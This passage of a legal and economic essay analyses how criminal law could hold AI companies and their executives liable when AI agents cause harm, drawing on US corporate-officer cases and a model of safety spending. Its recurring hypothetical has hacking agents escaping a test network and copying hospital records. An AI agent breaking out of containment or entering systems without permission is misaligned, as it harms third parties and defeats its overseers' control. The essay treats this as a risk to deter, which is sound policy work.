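In November 2024, about ten months before section 199 took effect, the British government tried to give companies that warning by publishing guidance on preventing fraud. The guidance covers matters such as risk assessment, training and regular review, but it is too general to have shown OpenAI whether a test of hacking models with their safeguards off may have any outside connection. A more useful guide would answer that question and specify who must be on duty to stop the agents. It would need frequent revision, since precautions that seemed reasonable before July would seem inadequate now.

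Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to reduce safety controls to record their risk assessment, the containment they rely on and who approved the decision. They think a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This advice is sensible, but it could encourage paperwork rather than testing. A long assessment by people who never tried to break out of the test environment is less useful than a few hours of trying to do so. The documents can also help the prosecution if they show that someone identified the weakness and a manager approved the plan anyway.

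### Whether a reversed burden would survive in US courts

The Supreme Court held in 1970 that the US Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature can still make the defendant prove some defences, and distinguishing elements from defences has been difficult ever since.

Two murder cases show when a state may put the burden of proof on the defendant. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine rule that presumed malice unless the defendant proved he had killed in the heat of passion. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), it upheld a law that defined murder as an intentional killing and let the defendant reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. Although the rules look very similar, New York had not made malice part of the crime, so its prosecutors had already proved everything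 in the definition. Ten years later, the Court even allowed Ohio to make a defendant prove self-defence.

On this reasoning, the failure-to-prevent offence has a good chance of being upheld if Congress drafts it carefully. The statute would define the crime as developing and deploying a system that causes serious harm, and mention precautions only in the defence. If it defined the crime as carelessly causing harm, the prosecutor would have to prove carelessness.

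A company's lawyers would reply that this is only a drafting trick, because deploying an AI system is lawful and often useful, and a company that does so is blameworthy only if it took too few precautions. They could quote Slabe, who describes his proposal as in substance "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". The Court said in *Patterson* that the Constitution limits how far the burden can be shifted, but did not say exactly where the limits lie. A fine on a company would probably be easier to defend than a prison sentence, because the Court has long tolerated regulatory crimes without proof of fault when the penalties are modest, though a fine big enough to worry a large AI company would not be modest.

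Slabe's American precedents help with only part of this problem. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, so Congress can punish a company for a failure of prevention. But for that crime the prosecutor must prove that the company acted wilfully. Slabe also relies on *United States v. Park* (1975), which allowed the conviction of a company's president over violations by employees. Under *Park*, an officer who claims to have been powerless to prevent a violation must produce some evidence, but the government keeps the final burden of proof.

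Congress could apply the same arrangement to companies. OpenAI would have to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. This version would be much less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, and the company would still have to produce its records in court. But in a close case, such as the one where the jurors see a 30 per cent chance that the precautions were reasonable, the company would be acquitted.

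## Making chief executives and other named officers answerable

A company convicted of a crime pays a fine, and its shareholders bear the cost. Several politicians and commentators now want the people who run AI companies to face prosecution themselves. Participants in the debate confuse four rules that would convict different people, and the proposals sound alike because most of them mention prison.

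Automatic liability makes a chief executive guilty whenever the company's agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A rule against knowing disregard punishes an officer who knew of a serious risk and went ahead. A power-to-prevent rule punishes an officer who could have stopped a violation and didn't, even if the officer didn't know about it. A certification rule requires an officer to sign a statement that certain safety controls exist and work, and penalizes the officer if the statement is false.

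Suppose a laboratory wants to measure how well its agents can hack. A security engineer warns the head of research that the test network has a poorly secured connection to the internet. The head of research wants results by Friday, so he runs the test without fixing the connection or telling the chief executive. A month earlier, the chief executive had signed a statement for a regulator that staff had tested the network and found it sealed. She relied on a report from the head of research, who had invented the test and its result. The agents get out and copy a hospital's patient records.

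| Rule | Who is guilty |
|---|---|
| Automatic liability | The chief executive, because she held the post |
| Knowing disregard | The head of research, because he had the warning |
| Power to prevent | The head of research and probably the chief executive, because either could have stopped the test |
| Certification | Not the chief executive, if the rule requires a deliberate lie; the head of research, if it also covers false reports to the person who signs |

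### The calls to prosecute executives

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont comes closest to automatic liability. "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law," Sanders (2026) wrote in October, after listing a fake homicide tip, 20 fraudulent visa applications and the hacking of websites. He argued that the police would arrest anyone else who did these things, and that AI chief executives should face the same standard. But a person who phones in a fake tip knows that it is fake. Under the same standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew what the agent was doing, and most such cases would fail. His proposal would work only if the law required less proof of guilt for executives than for other people.

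Sanders is also sponsoring a bill that carries a prison sentence. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Charles (2026), in *Socialists Sanders and Casar Want 20 Years in Prison for AI Innovators*, names Representative Greg Casar as the other sponsor. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compares the penalty to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The crime would be building a forbidden kind of system, so the ban would not cover an executive whose ordinary purchasing agent broke into a venue's booking system.

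Opinion writers on the left and right have suggested something close to automatic liability. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) raises the question of whether executives would add stronger safeguards if they faced prosecution whenever a system they had created committed an unlawful act. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, uses Hammurabi's laws as a model for making companies and individuals strictly liable for harm their systems cause. Those laws imposed the death penalty on a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. However, a chief executive cannot inspect every act of an agent the way a Babylonian builder could inspect every wall he put up.

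Senator Murphy's remarks go further than the reported text of his bill with Hawley. 葉 reports him as saying that the companies responsible for hacking agents and their senior executives must face punishment, and that executives could go to jail if their products do damage. His press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced legislation to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". But the bill's reported tests apply to operators and developers, which will usually be companies, and a company cannot be imprisoned. Unless the final text names officers, a prosecutor would probably have to show that an executive personally took part in the offence. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties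 for AI companies* (2026), but these would not reach officers either if they applied only to companies.

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, compares AI chief executives to drunk drivers. He argues that they know AI is dangerous, just as everyone knows that driving drunk makes a crash more likely, and that they should risk years in prison if they push ahead without the necessary safeguards. His examples include an AI that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies trial data for a dangerous drug.

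The comparison with drunk driving supports punishing officers who knowingly disregard a risk better than it supports making them automatically liable. A drunk driver is guilty because he chose to drive, even if he hits nobody, while a sober driver whose brakes fail without warning has committed no crime, even if he kills somebody. Drunk-driving law also sets a clear limit, which is 0.08 per cent blood alcohol in most US states. AI testing has no such number, so a legislature would have to prohibit something equally definite, such as running hacking agents on a network that no outsider has tried to break out of.

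Baker thinks existing law is enough if state prosecutors are willing to use it. That is plausible when people die. In 1983 a worker at Film Recovery Systems, an Illinois firm that used cyanide to recover silver from old film, died from the fumes. State prosecutors won murder convictions against three managers, including the firm's president. After an appeals court overturned the convictions, all three pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors would have more trouble with another of Baker's examples, in which an AI scrambles a bank's records, because few ordinary state crimes cover an executive who carelessly lets that happen.

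The most limited of these proposals comes from an investor in Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that corporate fines have become "just another line item". He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says his own legal exposure there kept him awake. He wants consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

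### Automatic liability and the number of agents

Automatic liability would be easy to apply, since a court would need to know only what the agent did and who ran the company that day. Chief executives also could not excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what the agents were doing. The main weakness is that agents do so many tasks that even rare failures would add up. If one task in ten million ended in an act that would be a crime if a person did it, and a company's agents carried out 50 million tasks a day, its chief executive would be liable for five crimes a day. Doubling the safety budget might reduce that to two or three, but she would still be liable for crimes every day.

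Prosecutors could not charge all of these crimes, so they would have to choose which ones to pursue. Baker's own column gives a good reason to worry about how they would choose. He expects that after a serious incident, the present attorney general would threaten a prosecution to make the company pay off the president. Such a threat would be very easy to make under a law that left every AI chief executive guilty all the time.

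Some state courts have also refused to jail people under similar rules. In 1959 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a $500 fine for a tavern owner whose staff had served minors without his knowledge, but struck out his three-month jail sentence. In 1983 Georgia's highest court went further and threw out the conviction of a convenience-store chain's president, after an employee had sold alcohol to a minor in his absence. It thought civil penalties, such as the loss of a licence, could protect the public well enough.

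### What an executive would have to know

A rule against knowing disregard avoids these problems, but "knew of a serious risk" can mean several things. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. If such general knowledge were enough, all three would be guilty each time they released a model, and an executive who had said nothing would be better off. If the prosecutor must prove that the executive knew about a specific security flaw in a specific test network, almost no chief executive will be guilty, since such details rarely reach them.

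A workable rule would fall somewhere in between. Kajunju argued to Johnson that only the first company to have an escape can plead ignorance, and the same reasoning could apply to a person. An executive who has read that agents escaped from three networks of the same design, and then approves a fourth test on that design, knows about a specific danger even if nobody has found the security flaw.

Tsetis's example of underfunding is a less clear case of knowing disregard. A leader who gives the safety team half of what it asked for may honestly believe that half is enough. Punishing the leader because that belief was unreasonable is closer to punishing negligence than knowing disregard. The underfunding becomes knowing disregard if the team explained in writing which test it would have to cancel and what might go wrong.

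### Certificates and the industry's objection

California nearly adopted a certification rule for AI in 2024. An early version of SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, organised a letter from founders who objected that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury means lying on purpose, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones that August, though a senior officer would still have had to sign the statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

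Wiener was right about perjury, but the founders reasonably worried about what they would have to sign, because nobody can honestly certify that a new model will never do serious harm. The statement should be about facts that someone can check, such as "An outside team spent ten days trying to break out of this network and failed." Prosecutors could do little with a statement like "Our models are safe," because it is an opinion.

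If Congress required such a certificate, it might not need to create a new crime, since federal law already punishes deliberate false statements to the government with up to five years in prison. A chief executive who signs a false statement in good faith, as in the laboratory example, is harder to hold responsible. A statute could require her to make reasonable inquiries before signing, such as reading the outside team's report herself rather than a summary by the person who wants to run the test. The law on company accounts has relied on officers' certificates for more than twenty years.

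No American law in force appears to make AI executives personally guilty of their agents' acts. SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after the veto, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million falls on the developer. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September also make each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text that Roll Call quotes. At the next day's Senate hearing, LaCasse reports, Hawley complained that executives admit their product is out of control and then say they are not responsible for it.

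Other countries have gone somewhat further with technology companies in general. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its replies to the regulator's questions. That manager commits an offence if the company fails to reply properly and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Chinese data laws allow fines on the person directly in charge. In 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, and its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Both countries' rules show that a legislature can attach a narrow duty to a named person, though neither makes an officer guilty of whatever an AI agent does.

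### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

US food and drug law has had a power-to-prevent rule since 1943. Buffalo Pharmacal, a New York company, bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and posted them to customers. Some of the drugs were mislabelled and one was below its stated strength. The government charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, under a statute that makes such shipments a crime regardless of intent. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, though there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. The trial court fined him and put him on probation for 60 days.

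In *United States v. Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that because customers could not protect themselves, the law could put the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". It left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees stood in that relation.

*United States v. Park* (1975) set out most of the missing test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors told him in 1970 about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse, and wrote to him in January 1972 about rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park asked his head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. In March inspectors found that conditions had improved but that rodents were still getting at the food. A jury convicted Park on five counts,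 and the court fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The prosecutor must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. Officers must look for violations, fix them and set up systems to prevent them. The Court called this duty "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run such companies. It also accepted that nobody has to do the impossible, so Park could have argued that he was powerless to keep the rats out. But he had relied on his subordinates, even though the trouble in Philadelphia had already given him a reason not to.

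Jack DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison over a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. Jack owned Quality Egg, the Iowa company whose eggs caused the outbreak, and Peter was its chief operating officer. Inspectors found live and dead rodents and frogs around the hens. The government agreed that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, and both pleaded guilty to the minor offence of shipping adulterated food. The judge gave each of them three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

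The DeCosters appealed their prison terms. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld the terms by two votes to one. The court noted that their three-month terms were short, that the maximum was a year, and that the men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for somebody else's crime. One judge in the majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge thought a prison sentence required a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so it is still unsettled whether an officer who was not negligent can go to prison.

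A second salmonella case shows that an executive who knowingly breaks the law can receive a much longer sentence. Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, whose products were linked to nine deaths. When laboratory results for one batch were late, he wrote "just ship it" in an email. A jury found that he had knowingly sold contaminated food, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

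The same food and drug statute covered Tsetis's supplement company, Nutrafol, so he could have committed a crime there without knowing of any risk. The rule he lost sleep over was therefore stricter than the one he recommends for AI.

### Extending the doctrine to AI agents

The doctrine extends a company's offence to the officer who could have prevented it, so it is useless if the company has committed no offence. Hacking, unlike shipping contaminated eggs, normally requires intent, so an officer of an AI company has nothing to answer for when its agents break in on their own. A statute would need these parts:

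- an offence that a company commits if an agent it runs enters another's computer without permission, whatever anybody intended
- a clause that applies the offence to "any responsible corporate officer", the phrase in the Clean Water Act
- a description of the authority that makes an officer responsible, such as the power to approve or stop a test
- a low maximum penalty, with a higher one for officers who knew of the danger
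- a defence for officers who did everything in their power

Under existing food and drug law, a first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a repeated or fraudulent one up to three.

The low maximum penalty matters for constitutional reasons. The court in *DeCoster* accepted a conviction without a guilty mind partly because the penalty was relatively small and the conviction would not gravely damage the men's reputations. The point about reputation is debatable for anyone sent to prison, and more so for the head of a famous AI company. If Congress set a long sentence without mentioning intent, courts would probably read a knowledge requirement into the statute. The Supreme Court did so in *Staples v. United States* (1994), where a gun owner facing up to ten years in prison said he had not known his rifle could fire automatically.

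The Constitution also requires fair warning. "Responsible officer" had a fairly clear meaning in a warehouse, where somebody was in charge of the building. At an AI laboratory, one team may train the model, another build the test network and a third watch the logs, while the chief executive approves the budget for all three. The statute could require each company to record who may approve and who may stop each kind of deployment, so that officers would know in advance what they could be charged with. If a company kept no such record, the chief executive would be responsible.

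The defence of powerlessness is the hardest part of the rule to draft. A chief executive can always prevent an escape by cancelling the test. If the law counts that as a power to prevent, the defence will never succeed and liability becomes automatic. If it does not, she can plead that no known method makes an agent fully reliable, and hardly anyone will be convicted. One solution is to require her to cancel or postpone a test only if a competent check using existing methods would have revealed the danger beforehand.

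### Foresight, recruitment and bad news

Executives can fairly object that they cannot foresee what each agent will do. Supporters of a power-to-prevent rule can reply that Park had to have a system for keeping rats out of warehouses even though he could not foresee each rat, and that an AI executive would likewise need a system for keeping agents inside test networks.

A 1976 case, *United States v. Starr*, raised a problem close to that of an AI agent that ignores instructions. An officer of a food company argued that mice had entered his warehouse because someone had ploughed a nearby field, and that the janitor had ignored orders to clean up. The appeals court rejected both excuses because mice predictably run from a plough, and an officer who gives an order has to check that somebody carries it out. On that reasoning, an AI executive could not defend herself by showing that the agents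 had instructions to stay inside the network.

But warehouses had dealt with mice for centuries, and the remedies were cheap and well known, whereas methods for controlling advanced agents are new and imperfect. The objection therefore still has some force for the first accident of its kind.

Another worry is that able people will refuse the job. Food, drug and supplement companies still find chief executives eighty years after *Dotterweich*, which is some evidence against this. Tsetis says the accountability helped him win customers' trust and build a company worth billions. Yet prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly and usually asked for small penalties, so its history is weak evidence about the effects of a rule with long prison terms. Founders who own much of an AI company would probably stay whatever the rule. The head of safety is easier to lose, since a cautious engineer with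 other offers may not risk prison to oversee somebody else's product. An employer can promise to pay an officer's legal costs but can't protect the officer from prison. A harsh rule could therefore leave that post to people who underestimate the danger.

The third objection is that staff will stop reporting bad news upward. How likely this is depends on the rule. Don Blankenship ran the coal company Massey Energy and received daily reports of safety violations at its mines. In 2010 an explosion at one of them killed 29 men. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules there, and the reports helped prove what he knew. An executive who learned from his case might ask for fewer reports. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, but running a company in which warnings get lost is not enough to prove it. The prosecutor must show that the executive believed the fact was probably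 true and took active steps to avoid confirming it.

Under a power-to-prevent rule, ignorance is no defence, so executives have a reason to want bad news early. Tsetis says his own legal exposure led him to make sure he heard about problems before anyone could play them down. Lower-level employees, however, may have a reason to stay quiet, because an engineer who reports that she misconfigured a network may be giving prosecutors evidence against herself.

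A partial solution is to protect people who report problems, as aviation does. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI statute could similarly forbid prosecutors from using an internal warning against the employee who gave it, but let them use it to prove what an executive knew. SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerned about catastrophic risks and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which will make it hard for executives who receive them to claim they weren't warned.

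### Naming somebody to take the blame

A company that must name a responsible person may choose someone expendable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them rather than on the panel's designers.

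Prosecutors can make the same mistake on their own. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 men, prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter over their handling of a pressure test. They dropped those charges in 2015. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and got probation, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence. BP had pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but none of its senior executives faced that charge.

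An AI company would likely name a young "agent safety officer" who must sign every deployment. Suppose he has no staff, reports to the head of product and receives 60 requests a day. Spending eight minutes on each would take his whole working day and leave no time for testing. If an agent escapes, a prosecutor will find his name on the form. Automatic liability at least avoids putting the blame on a junior officer, because it names only the chief executive. A certification rule is the most likely to put it there unless the statute specifies who must sign.

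The responsible corporate officer doctrine offers some protection to people without real authority, since *Park* requires it for liability. But *Dotterweich* extends the offence to everyone with "a responsible share" in the transaction, which could include a warehouse foreman or a security engineer. The four dissenting judges in *Dotterweich* objected to letting prosecutors and juries decide who had such a share. An AI statute could exclude anyone who lacked the power to stop the deployment, and could make it a separate offence for a company to name an officer it knew lacked that power.

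### The powers a named officer needs

To prevent the agents' escape at the laboratory, someone had to hear the engineer's warning, pay for the repair, order the research staff to make it, and delay Friday's test until they had finished. An officer who could do only three of these things would not have prevented the escape. A fair rule would therefore punish an officer only if the company had given that officer information, a budget, authority over the people involved, and the power to stop a deployment.

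Each of these has to work in practice. The officer needs to see the incident log and hear from engineers directly, because a summary by the head of research would have left out the warning. If an outside test of the network costs $400,000 and the officer can spend only $50,000 without approval, whoever approves the rest decides whether the test happens. The officer's authority has to cover the research staff as well as the officer's own team. The power to stop a test is of little use if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for using it, or if the agents run at night when nobody on duty can switch them off.

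Small companies may not be able to give one employee all this power. Responsibility would then stay with whoever kept the rest of it, usually the chief executive. If the safety officer asks in writing for the $400,000 test and the chief executive refuses, the risk of prosecution should pass from the officer to the chief executive. A new officer also needs a reasonable time, perhaps 90 days, to inspect what a predecessor left behind. Whoever appointed the officer would remain responsible during that period.

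On these terms, whether the chief executive in the laboratory example was convicted could depend on what she had done long before the test. If she had given the engineer a way to report problems without going through the head of research, and had put someone independent in charge of stopping tests, she could show that she had used her power and that the head of research had thwarted her by lying. If she had closed that reporting channel because it slowed down research, she would be guilty along with him, even if she never heard about the weak connection.

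## How each rule changes what a company spends on safety

A chief executive who has to approve a $400,000 test of a network will want to know what an escape would cost her company. Economists have a standard model of accidents for such decisions, in which a company chooses the safety spending that makes its own expected costs as low as possible. In symbols, it chooses x to minimise

x + q × p(x) × min(H, A)

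Here x is the spending on safety, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of spending, and H is the size of the harm. A is the company's assets. A company can't pay more than it has, so its payment is capped at min(H, A), the smaller of H and A. The chance that somebody identifies the company and a court holds it liable is q. Society's cost is x + p(x) × H, since the victims suffer the whole loss whether or not anyone compensates them.

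Suppose a company plans to run hacking agents that would do $200 million of damage if they escaped. It can spend nothing on safety, $2 million on monitoring, or $6 million on monitoring and a better network. The figures in the table are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| Spending on safety | Chance of an escape | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
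| 2 | 4% | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 1% | 2 | 8 |

Society does best if the company spends $6 million. If the company has at least $200 million and always has to pay for the harm, it faces the same costs as society, so it will spend $6 million without a regulator requiring it. Most proposals for AI agents would change who bears the loss, how much money is available to pay victims, or the value of q.

### Companies that cannot pay

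Suppose the company has only $50 million in assets but always has to answer for the harm. If it spends nothing on safety, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million, so its expected cost is $5 million. If it spends $2 million, its expected cost, including that spending, is $4 million, and if it spends $6 million, it is $6.5 million. It will therefore spend $2 million. With assets of $20 million, the three expected costs are $2 million, $2.8 million and $6.2 million, so the company will spend nothing.

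Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such parties also take on too many risky projects. The company with $50 million would spend $2 million on safety and run its agents for a gain of $4.5 million, even though running them at that level of safety spending costs society $10 million.

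Raising a penalty from $200 million to $800 million doesn't make a company with only $50 million spend more on safety, because it loses the $50 million either way. A criminal fine would come out of the same money, so a new corporate offence would change the company's safety spending only through orders that don't involve payment, such as an order to withdraw a model.

A leading AI laboratory could pay $200 million, but the caterer couldn't, and neither could many start-ups that sell agents. Large companies have the same problem when the harm is more than they can pay for. If every amount in the example were a thousand times bigger, a laboratory with $50 billion would spend too little to prevent a $200 billion disaster.

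### What identification is worth

Suppose the company has ample assets but only a 25 per cent chance of having to pay. Its totals are $5 million, $4 million and $6.5 million, so it spends $2 million. These totals match those of the company with $50 million, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. If that chance rises to 90 per cent, the totals are $18 million, $9.2 million and $7.8 million, so the company spends $6 million. It switches from $2 million to $6 million when the chance passes two-thirds.

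If signed credentials raised q that much, they would cut society's cost from $10 million to $8 million, so they would be worth having for less than $2 million. But the company's own expected cost would rise from $4 million to $7.8 million, so it would have a good reason not to sign voluntarily. Signatures also would not change q for an agent that breaks in without showing its credential.

Besides identification, q depends on whether the victim brings a claim and wins it. Suppose signatures let victims identify the company 95 per cent of the time, but a victim has only a 60 per cent chance of proving negligence. Then q is 57 per cent, and the company still spends $2 million. In this example, a signature rule works only alongside a liability rule that makes claims easier to win. Victims that choose not to sue, such as Hugging Face, lower q further.

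Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that earlier writers treated the party nobody catches and the party that can't pay as the same problem, although the two need different remedies. If a company might avoid being found liable, a court can raise the damages to make up for that chance. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give the usual formula, which divides the harm by the probability of being found liable. With q at 25 per cent, the damages would be $800 million, and the company would again expect to pay $200 million per escape. This works only if the company has $800 million, so it doesn't solve the problem of judgment-proof companies.

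### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence works as well as strict liability if a court can see everything a company spends on safety and treats anything under $6 million as careless. A rich company that spends $6 million owes no damages, so its total cost is $6 million, compared with $10 million if it spends $2 million.

Negligence even leads some companies to spend more on safety than strict liability does. Suppose the company has $120 million. Under strict liability, its total cost is $6.8 million if it spends $2 million on safety and $7.2 million if it spends $6 million, so it chooses the lower amount. Under negligence, spending $6 million frees it from liability, so its total cost is only $6 million and it chooses the higher amount. Shavell proved that this holds generally for parties whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm. The company with $50 million still spends $2 million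 under either rule.

Negligence works less well when a court can't check all of a company's safety spending. A judge can check whether the company bought monitoring software, but may not be able to tell whether its engineers spent weeks seriously trying to break out of the network. If the court can judge only the first $2 million of precautions, the company will stop there and leave the chance of an escape at 4 per cent. Under strict liability, a company that can pay damages has a reason to spend the other $4 million, because that cuts its expected damages from $8 million to $2 million.

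The two rules also affect how many agents a company runs. Suppose the hacking test is worth $7 million to the company. Even with the best precautions, the test costs society $8 million, so the company shouldn't run it. Under negligence, the company spends $6 million on the test, owes nothing for any escape and gains $1 million. Under strict liability, it cancels the test because it would expect to lose $1 million. This difference matters for products used on a huge scale. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI search summaries contained mistakes about 10 per cent of the time, and calculates that this could mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. Most would do no harm, but under negligence Google would owe nothing even for the harmful ones if it had taken reasonable care.

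Strict liability can also make a company cancel a test that society should want. If the test would teach other companies $5 million worth of lessons about security, its total value is $12 million, but the company can't charge for those lessons and would still cancel. People therefore have a reason to prefer negligence if they expect AI to bring large benefits that its makers can't charge for, and strict liability if they expect large harms even from careful companies.

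The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would affect spending much as a negligence rule does. Courts can make mistakes under either rule, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear being wrongly found negligent may take excessive care or avoid useful work.

### Whether a company gains by not looking for risks

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the network has a hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would give the agents a 50 per cent chance of escaping. The expected harm is then $10 million. The $400,000 test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $1 million. Since the repair is needed only one time in ten, testing and repairing cost $500,000 on average.

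Under strict liability, a company with enough money will pay for the test because it saves $9.5 million. Under a negligence rule that punishes only companies that ignored known flaws, a company that skips the test owes nothing, so testing would waste money and might produce evidence against the company. A court can change that by treating the failure to test as careless in itself, but only if it knows that a competent company would have run the test. That is easier to show for a leaky test network than for a danger that nobody has looked for yet.

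Strict liability can discourage a company from investigating after an accident. Suppose its agents have done $200 million of damage and the victim has a 25 per cent chance of tracing them to the company. If the company stays silent, its expected payment is $50 million. If it searches its records, finds the intrusion and discloses it, it will probably have to pay the full $200 million. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show that strict corporate liability can discourage firms from investigating their own staff for this reason, and favour reducing the penalty for firms that monitor and report. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can also discourage monitoring.

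A discount for reporting could remove the incentive to conceal an intrusion. Suppose a company that discloses an intrusion pays only for the $200 million of harm, while one that conceals it pays $1 billion if caught. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, concealment costs $250 million on average, which is more than disclosure. The discount should not cover failures to test beforehand, or a company could save money on testing and still get the discount by reporting every escape.

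### The executive's own costs

The person who approves the spending may bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose the chief executive of the company with $50 million owns a tenth of it. Her share of the company's expected costs is $500,000 if it spends nothing, $400,000 if it spends $2 million, and $650,000 if it spends $6 million. She therefore prefers that it spend $2 million, which is also the best choice for the company.

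Suppose an escape also always led to a personal penalty that she would pay $10 million to avoid, which a prison sentence might be. Her expected costs would become $1.5 million, $800,000 and $750,000, so she would choose to spend $6 million. The main economic argument for personal liability is that it stops the company's lack of money from limiting the deterrent, because the executive can lose things the company can't, such as her freedom.

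The margin is small, however. If prosecutors charged her after only half of escapes, the expected costs would be $1 million, $600,000 and $700,000, and she would go back to spending $2 million on safety. A severe penalty may therefore change safety spending less than supporters hope if prosecutors rarely seek it.

Personal penalties can help even if the company is rich and pays for all the harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine an employee whose carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. Taking care requires effort that the employee values at $2,000. After an accident, the firm can withhold at most about $32,000 in wages, so the extra 3 per cent risk adds only about $970 to the employee's expected loss. The employee therefore stays careless, although the firm would much prefer that they took care. A $100,000 fine from the state, on top of the lost wages,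 raises the expected loss from carelessness to about $4,000, and the employee takes care.

The fine also benefits the firm. Employees will want higher pay for bearing the risk, but fewer accidents reduce the firm's total cost per unit from $50,000 to $38,000. AI laboratories may have especially little power to discipline their staff, since a researcher dismissed by one may soon find a job at another.

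Polinsky and Shavell would make firms strictly liable but punish employees only for carelessness. Careful employees would then not be punished, and the state would seldom have to imprison anyone. They would also subtract any fine the employee pays from what the firm owes, because otherwise the firm would pay more than the harm it caused and charge too much for its product. Their analysis supports holding officers liable for carelessness better than it supports automatic liability for chief executives. It also depends on courts being able to judge whether an officer was careful.

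### Indemnity and officers' insurance

If the company reimburses the executive for a $10 million fine, her costs go back to $500,000, $400,000 and $650,000, and she again spends $2 million on safety. The victims may also get less, because if the company pays her first, only $40 million of its $50 million is left for them.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows a company to reimburse an officer's criminal fines if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. An officer convicted under a power-to-prevent rule could easily meet that test if she didn't know about the danger. British law forbids companies to indemnify directors against criminal fines. Officers' insurance usually pays for lawyers and civil damages, but many policies exclude fines, and neither insurance nor reimbursement can spare an officer a prison sentence.

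A pay rise is less of a problem than reimbursement. If the company pays the executive an extra $100,000 for taking on a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty, she keeps the money whether or not the agents escape, so she still has just as much reason to prevent an escape.

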